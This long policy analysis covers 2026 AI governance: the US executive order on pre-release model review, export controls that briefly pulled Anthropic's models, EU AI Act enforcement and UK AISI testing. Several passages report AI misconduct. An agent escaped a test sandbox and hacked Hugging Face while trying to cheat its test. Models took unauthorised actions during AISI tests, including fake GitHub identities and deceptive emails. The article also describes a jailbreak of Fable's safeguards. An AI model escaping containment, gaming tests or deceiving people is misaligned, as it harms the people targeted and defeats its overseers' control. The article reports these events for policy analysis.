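Frazier and Rozenshtein, who both teach law, thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be. They accepted that 90 days was a real drawback, because a company that took part would launch later than a rival that did not. The government might also have struggled to keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. But they argued that cancelling the order would not keep the government out of AI releases. Officials would still get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case, and in a crisis they would improvise and probably go too far. They published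 this on 26 May, and something very similar to what they predicted happened 17 days later.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed an order after all on 2 June. The main change was to shorten the period from 90 days to 30. Sacks called this a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

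Much of the order concerns the government's own computer networks. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Section 3, which covers the review of new models, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details.

#### Which models count

Officials first had to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and related tasks, then set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials share the assessments with developers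 "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its model scored.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that it is unusual to give such a decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body like NIST. NIST, the parent of CAISI, has a role in designing the process. But the order does not require the NSA director to consult the Commerce Department, which includes both bodies, about the threshold. It also never mentions CAISI, which had been testing unreleased models for almost two years.

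#### What a developer can do

Section 3 offers developers three forms of cooperation:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

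Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, who might be power companies or banks. Many accounts, including the one in Breaking Defense, incorrectly describe them as running up to public release. The order does not specify how long partners would have the model before the public. If they had it for three weeks, the public could get it as late as 51 days after the government did. Sacks's claim that nobody would have to delay a launch is therefore plausible only if a company can do its final work on the model while officials and partners are examining it. A month is not much time for the testers either, since AISI estimated in 2024 that its full programme of tests would probably take longer.

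#### What the order does not require

A developer can ignore the review process without violating the executive order. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) found that the order includes no licensing requirement, mandatory testing or government veto over a launch.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, wrote on X, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He was right that a company cannot stop the NSA from assessing a model once it is on sale, because the agency can use it like any other customer. Before release, the NSA would normally need the company's help. The label imposes no duties, and it might attract customers because the order tells CISA to help local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered models where appropriate.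 But a company whose model received the label would be easy to single out if it refused to cooperate.

The clause against licensing is also limited to Section 3. It provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, so officials cannot cite Section 3 as their power to demand one. They can still use other laws, and Section 5 expressly preserves government departments' existing powers.

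Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the order for resting on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes its proposal, takes public comments and may have to defend the result in court. Under the order, the threshold is secret and nobody gets a right they could enforce against the government.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, worried more that the review might achieve too little. Its *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that major developers could decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or that the time allowed for review could be too short to find the risks. It also noted that storing sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems would create a target for attackers. The America First Policy Institute,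 a think tank close to Trump, was more positive, presenting the order as a way to standardise something companies already did, such as OpenAI's programme giving trusted defenders early access.

### The June restrictions on Anthropic's models

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released a new model in two versions with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5, for the general public, had the strongest protections Anthropic had used, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the restricted programme for defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI and private testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

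Administration officials had nevertheless tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

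#### What had alarmed the government

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get round Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic thought this trivial, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model the company tried, even its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new launch in the industry.

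Anthropic ran these tests and had a great deal to lose. But the government did not publish a rival analysis, and Anthropic says the government at first gave it only verbal evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, answered questions about the letter in Congress in July. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that he named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. But Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts can both be true only if someone judged the model too dangerous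 even with very good safeguards.

#### The legal basis

BIS used an "is-informed" letter, its way of privately telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two grounds the letter cited. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation also lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' capabilities gave that fear some factual basis, but it saw no precedent for using it to justify a rule covering every foreigner in every country.

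It is doubtful whether using an AI model counts as an export. A user in Toronto who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power.

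The government's best reply is probably that access can leak the technology itself, because a rival could train its own model on the answers (distillation). The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rules on disclosure to foreigners inside the United States exclude the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though someone could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay concludes that the letter's legal backing was "novel and uncertain". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

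#### How it ended

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign staff, to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 was back on sale on 1 July.

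Anthropic had meanwhile trained an additional classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company also promised designated government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for the tests. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick announced that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He did not explain what a model had to do to be aligned in this sense. Anthropic observed that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on.

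The government treated OpenAI similarly, but more mildly. On 26 June OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". The broad launch followed on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved it.

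### The August framework

The White House announced on Monday 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On Tuesday officials went through it with a larger group that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some attendees seem to have thought it was still a draft, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not determine whether it was final.

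The order had classified the benchmark but not the framework. The administration still did not plan to publish the framework, and an official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast everything that was unclassified. The available details come from people who attended the meetings or heard about them, mainly through Axios' *Scoop*.

| | Executive Order 14409 | The framework, as reported by Axios |
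|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber abilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded, with no restrictions once released |
| Government access | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, with a model as close to release as possible |
| Who is in charge | The NSA director determines the threshold | Officials from several parts of government carry out the review |
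| Protection of the model | Confidentiality, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Developers and government choose them together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

Nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". "National security risks" could cover biological weapons as well as cyberattacks, which would make the framework broader than the order, or it could just be another name for the cyber threshold.

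Axios did not specify whose employees would have their access limited. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, a company would have to stop or reduce its own use of its best model for up to a month, which would be expensive for a developer that relies on its models to write code. The limits would also address the danger of a model causing harm before its release, which a review before public release normally misses. In July OpenAI had confirmed that its models, at least one of them unreleased, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

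#### Open models and smaller developers

Because the framework excluded open models, it did not cover the Chinese developers that worried Washington most. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A voluntary scheme works only on companies that want the American government's goodwill, and Chinese developers have little reason to seek it. But the exclusion also covers American open models, which nobody can recall after release and whose developers might well have taken part.

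Smaller and open-source developers had mixed feelings about being left out. They would face fewer obstacles than the leading companies, which might help them catch up, but Nolan found that some feared customers would start to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Open-weight companies did not know whether they could even submit a model. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that companies the White House had not invited knew only what had leaked about the framework's contents, and many saw a few dominant firms settling the rules with officials in private.

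The fear about customers was still a prediction in August, but the complaint about unequal knowledge was already justified, because a developer that has not seen the definition of a covered model cannot plan for it. Frazier and Rozenshtein had raised a related problem in May, that by choosing the trusted partners, officials can decide which companies get to prepare for a new kind of attack and which have to wait.

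Others objected to the secrecy on principle. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" to have secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute told The Morning Dispatch that outsiders would not know if companies were building harmful capabilities and governments were using them. A columnist at Semafor agreed that secrecy did not inspire confidence, but suspected that the government had very little to hide, because nobody yet knew how to evaluate such models properly.

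### Was it licensing in practice?

By the time the framework was ready, several critics thought "voluntary" was the wrong word for it. Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step amounted to a licence, but together they did. The government had forced one company's models off the market. Two weeks later another company held back a launch at officials' request, and released the model widely only after they agreed. Every other developer could see what might happen if it refused. The president had gained control over the standards a model must meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it, all without a law from Congress. Conner feared that a president could use such control to favour political allies or punish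 a company he disliked, and pointed out that the Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February.

Analysts at right-leaning and free-market think tanks shared this complaint with Trump's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had described the order in June as involuntary licensing under another name. It added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street expected a more arbitrary and burdensome policy than Biden's.

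The best evidence for their view came from Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. In July, a member of Congress asked him how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the order. He was openly linking export controls to a review that was supposed to be optional.

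However, the order creates no duty to submit a model and no power to block its release. The Congressional Research Service saw it as a continuation of the government's mostly voluntary approach to AI. Lutnick's letter relied on export law that existed long before the order, so he could have sent it without the order. Nor did the letter enforce the review, which officials had not yet designed. Anthropic broke no rule when it released Fable 5 against the wishes of some officials. A real licensing system would have made that illegal, and would presumably also cover open models, which the framework does not.

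The June letter did not legally contradict the order's clause against licensing, because that clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3. Conner, who calls the letter a stark contradiction of the clause, has a much stronger case in practice. After 12 June, a developer of a closed American model with strong cyber capabilities had to assume that refusing a request could prevent the launch. For those few companies the review worked rather like a licence, at least that summer, though the evidence comes from two launches and one official's threat. It lacked features that make a licence tolerable for applicants, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. In Lawfare, Alan Rozenshtein called Lutnick's directive a "standardless export letter".

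Anthropic and Conner both accepted that the government may sometimes need to block a dangerous model. They wanted Congress to grant that power, with clear rules and access to the courts. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had been allowed to see it.

### The US review and British testing

The order brought the United States closer, at least formally, to the British approach that The New York Times had mentioned in May. In both countries, developers choose whether to hand over an unreleased model, and the testers cannot stop its launch. But the British government, which ran AISI, had never ordered a model off the market. Refusing either government's review risked some embarrassment, but a company that refused the US review also had to consider how BIS might respond.

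The American review covered fewer dangers than AISI's testing. The order's benchmark measures only cyber abilities, whereas AISI also tested for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control. CAISI's separate agreements with developers still covered biological and chemical risks.

The two governments also put different kinds of agency in charge. The NSA is an intelligence agency, and its director answers to the Pentagon. AISI has links with the intelligence services but belongs to a civilian department. An intelligence agency knows more about real attacks than a civilian institute can, but it is much less used to explaining its methods to outsiders. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, argued that oversight of AI belonged in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

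AISI also kept most of its individual results private, but it published some of its methods and findings. In the week that the White House decided not to publish its framework, Nolan reported on a finding that was awkward for both AISI and the developers. During cybersecurity tests in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. The US had no comparable practice of publishing to build on. The Congressional Research Service noted that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency about the tests.

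The framework's contents also mattered in practice to British testers. AISI had examined Fable 5 before its launch, but Lutnick's letter three days afterward covered every foreign person and made no exception for allied governments. When Axios asked in August whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, the British government did not reply. In October, Conner was still asking whether the framework prevented companies from sharing their models with other governments.

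## August to November 2026: the EU starts enforcing

On 2 August 2026, the day before the White House announced that its unpublished framework was finished, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The rules had applied to companies for a year, but the Commission could not punish those that broke them. Now it could demand documents, test models itself, tell a company to withdraw a model and impose fines. The AI Office does this work for the Commission, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

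### From questions to fines

The mildest of these powers is a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can ask a company for the documents the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to judge whether it complies. The Commission must state the purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The company must reply, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, pointed out that the Commission can fine it simply for refusing.

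If the answers don't show whether the company complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Commission's scientific advisers. The AI Office doesn't have to send questions before that kind of evaluation. Either way, it must consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

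The Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations on 20 July. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it, up to everything the company's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' work, which AISI could only request. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluations, after checking their business ties with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

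The Commission can then demand changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate", though the article does not expressly require an evaluation before this second request. A company may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request.

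The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must act within five years of the offence, but each new investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

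### Can the Commission act before a release?

Stan reported that the Commission could now evaluate models "before release". Articles 91 to 93 do not mention such a power, but they also do not limit the Commission to models already on sale.

The procedural rules come closer to review before release. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act. If a company were about to launch a dangerous model without the risk assessment that the Act requires, the Commission could presumably use this clause to block the launch. But the clause lets the Commission block a model, not test it, and it could also cover a model that customers already have.

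Evaluating a model before release is harder to justify, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that autumn that the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase. However, a restricted launch can count as reaching the market, so the Commission could evaluate a model like Claude Mythos Preview while only selected partners had it, provided one of them was using it in the EU.

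Stan's phrase is accurate in that limited sense, but misleading if readers take it to mean that developers must submit each new model and wait for a result.

### The first requests

The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and a legal briefing on Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU and 29 August was a Saturday.

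The Commission sent out two sets of questions. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq put the copyright group alone at more than 30, but Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi* gave a similar number for all the companies the Commission contacted. Virkkunen's two figures add up to about 30, so Mondaq may have mistaken the total for the size of one group.

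The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. One was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work. The guidance could matter more than the questions in the long run, because the Code of Practice leaves developers a good deal of freedom over these evaluations.

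The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, among others, for information. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission did not ask every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some.

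Each request was titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company into thinking it didn't have to answer. According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to reply to a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system, such as a chatbot built on the company's own model, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Article 91 contains no such exception for models, so the companies had to answer.

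The AI Office also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints, including from businesses that build products on someone else's model. The office might learn things from these reports that a developer would prefer not to disclose.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The incident that tested the new regime happened in July, before the Commission had any of these powers. An AI agent running on two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. It reached the internet through a flaw in another company's software that the maker did not know about, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agent was trying to cheat on the test it was taking, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

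On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before telling the public. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report, though Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questioned whether the Act required one.

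Soares reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, called it an "uncomfortable coincidence" that the break-in came days before enforcement began, and complained that Europe had responded with silence. The agent's break-in involved two of the dangers that the Code of Practice tells developers to prepare for, a cyberattack and a loss of human control.

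All this happened during testing, and lawyers told reporters that the Act's exemption for research and testing covered such incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the case as a test of whether the law covers models that escape. The Commission official who said that the rules did not apply during testing added that the Act does apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

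Virkkunen went further, telling Reuters that the Act covers the whole life cycle of these models, according to Cointelegraph. Article 55 partly supports her, since it requires companies to deal with systemic risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it. The exemption may also be a weak defence in Sol's case. OpenAI had put GPT-5.6, the generation that includes Sol, on general sale on 9 July. If customers already had that model when the agent escaped, OpenAI could hardly argue that the model had not yet reached the market.

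A court may eventually have to choose between these readings of the law, and each has an awkward result. On the lawyers' reading, a developer could keep its most dangerous model in testing for months, and the AI Office could do nothing even if the model attacked European companies. On the official's reading, the Act would apply only after the escape, too late to prevent the damage. Virkkunen's reading would allow earlier action, but it would send European regulators into American laboratories to examine models that nobody in Europe can buy.

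### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies first gave the AI Office documents about the incidents voluntarily. Constantin wrote in October, citing Euronews, that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said only that requests on security, outside evaluation and monitoring had gone out. That also describes the August letters, so it is unclear how much of this was new.

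In questions reported in November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised these questions from an article by Maximilian Henning in Rapporteur.

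By early December, the Commission's only publicly known enforcement steps were requests for information. Several outlets said the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but it can send questions without opening the formal proceedings that lead to a fine. There was no public sign that it had opened such proceedings, evaluated a model under Article 92 or asked a company to withdraw a model.

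### Staff, scientists and a German institute

A staff shortage may partly explain this. Stan reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, close to the 38 that Soares gave for the safety team. Of the AI Office's 145 staff, another 34 worked on regulation and compliance. AISI had more than twice as many technical staff as the safety team, but it needed developers' consent for access, while the AI Office could demand access by law.

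The Commission has to compete with private companies for AI specialists, and it planned to rely partly on outside scientists and specialised safety firms (Bertuzzi, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It had appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve for two years, and most work at universities. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

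The panel can issue a formal alert that can prompt an evaluation, and it can ask the Commission to demand information from a company. The Commission can also appoint panel members as evaluators without a public call. Virkkunen called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control. By then, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators had also had such incidents, Punto Informatico reported. The panel's 60 members are part-time advisers with other jobs, so they cannot replace a permanent team that tests one model after another.

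The AI Office can also turn to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

Germany meanwhile decided to build its own testing body. Its National Security Council approved an AI security institute on 8 June, and by early August a small core team was working inside two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, describes the British AISI as an inspiration for the plan. The German institute is meant to advise the government and evaluate frontier models, not to enforce the AI Act. The AI Office oversees the EU market, but each member state is responsible for its own national security, so without its own institute Germany would depend on what foreign institutes chose to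 share.

Much about the German institute was still undecided, including its permanent home, its legal form and whether it would study more than cyber risks. Most proposals put its budget between €60 million and €75 million a year, close to AISI's. LawAI suggested setting it up as a state-owned company so that it could pay more than an ordinary German public body.

LawAI also saw a problem with the temporary arrangement, because the Federal Network Agency helps to enforce the AI Act in Germany. If a developer voluntarily showed the institute an unreleased model, the agency could in theory use what it learned to ask the Commission to act against the developer. A well-advised developer might therefore decline to show the institute anything. AISI is not a regulator, which may be one reason companies have been willing to give it early access. The AI Office can insist on seeing a model, but companies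 have less reason to show it anything beyond what the law requires.

### Dialogue or early action

In a letter sent before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the authorities had too often learned about problems from the companies. He called for independent evaluations, according to Key4biz's *AI Act e obblighi di trasparenza*.

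The Commission preferred what an official called a "constructive dialogue". This fits the law, since Articles 91, 92 and 93 all let the AI Office talk to a company before using the powers they grant. A regulator with about 40 safety specialists also depends on companies to explain their systems, and a court could overturn a badly prepared order, which could weaken later ones.

Some supporters of firm enforcement disagreed with Touzet about where to begin. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven". She feared that cyberattacks and escaping models would take up the Commission's resources, leaving little for risks to fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, hoped that the AI Office would work closely with the officials who regulate online platforms.

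Pressure from Washington gave the Commission another reason for caution. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to make it pay "a very big price", Soares reported. Michael McNamara, who had helped negotiate the AI Omnibus, warned Bertuzzi that the Trump administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American business. The Commission also wanted American support for a global agreement on AI, and a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would probably have made that support harder to get. There is no evidence that these concerns held back any particular decision.

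In November, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to go further. According to Uuk, whose newsletter is published by the Future of Life Institute, they wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, to fine developers and remove models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims, for instance about their computing power and test results.

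Starting with questions was reasonable, especially in August, because the AI Office may evaluate a model for compliance only if the company's information is insufficient. By November this was a weaker excuse for going slowly on the summer's incidents, because Article 92 separately lets the Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk. The Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which suggests Benifei was right about how much it relied on the companies for basic facts.

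On 1 December, four months into the period that Touzet thought would set the tone, Virkkunen promised that the Commission would fully use its enforcement powers. According to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026), she said that a provider may not continue to develop, sell or use a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable.

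## September to December 2026: who tests first, and whether testing becomes compulsory

On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed AISI before.

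### The launch of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic designed Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity and the life sciences and did not offer it to the public. Users got access through verification programmes, one for people who defend computer systems and another for life scientists, which Anthropic said it had developed with the US government. The model also had relaxed safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to add partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

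Anthropic may not have been free to choose those partners. In August, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was deciding who got early access to restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a decision the companies used to make themselves. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

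British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Semafor reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) that others in Britain feared Washington would soon be the only government reviewing frontier models.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, was calmer in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". De Zoete added that his staff spoke to Anthropic and other developers daily and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

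Astra makes it harder to explain why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic's launch, and classified its cybersecurity capability as "critical". So a model could be very dangerous in the wrong hands and still go to British testers first. The more likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI was about to sell Astra to the public, so there was little point in hiding it from an ally, whereas Mythos 5.1 had weaker safeguards and was staying with a small group of Americans.

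Parliament also had trouble finding out what AISI was doing. On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for an answer. AISI then proposed a date during a recess, when members would be away.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from ONCD, the office that had briefed companies on the executive order in May. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company would comment, though Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.

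The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. He had met Trump at the United Nations two days earlier, on a trip he was using to promote AISI as a leader in AI safety.

It is unclear which models the request affected besides Mythos 5.1. ITPro linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. If AISI did miss the chance to test these before launch, it could still examine them afterwards like any other customer, but too late for the companies to fix any weaknesses before release.

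#### The American case

A senior administration official told Politico that the US wanted to review the models first "because they're American companies", and to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got access.

The second reason has some force. Until somebody repairs the flaws that a model like Mythos finds, each additional organisation with access is another place the model or its findings could leak from. A government that gets the model early can protect its own networks before anyone else has the means to attack them. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, gave some indirect support to this caution in October when he said that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

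The argument supports a short head start, but the delay for Mythos 5.1 was longer than that. American organisations had been using the model for more than three weeks when Politico's report came out. Under Executive Order 14409, the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to trusted partners, so American testers should have finished by 1 September. Their work may have continued after the launch, or officials may have wanted to keep the model in the country for a while whatever the tests found.

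The official also said that the US had applied the policy to "every new frontier model". This can be true of GPT-6 Astra only if the US finished testing it early enough for AISI to test it before 3 September. That is possible, and it would mean that the two countries can test a model one after the other when nobody restricts it afterwards.

#### The British case

The British government replied that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone, Business Standard reported. It also insisted the two countries were still working closely together.

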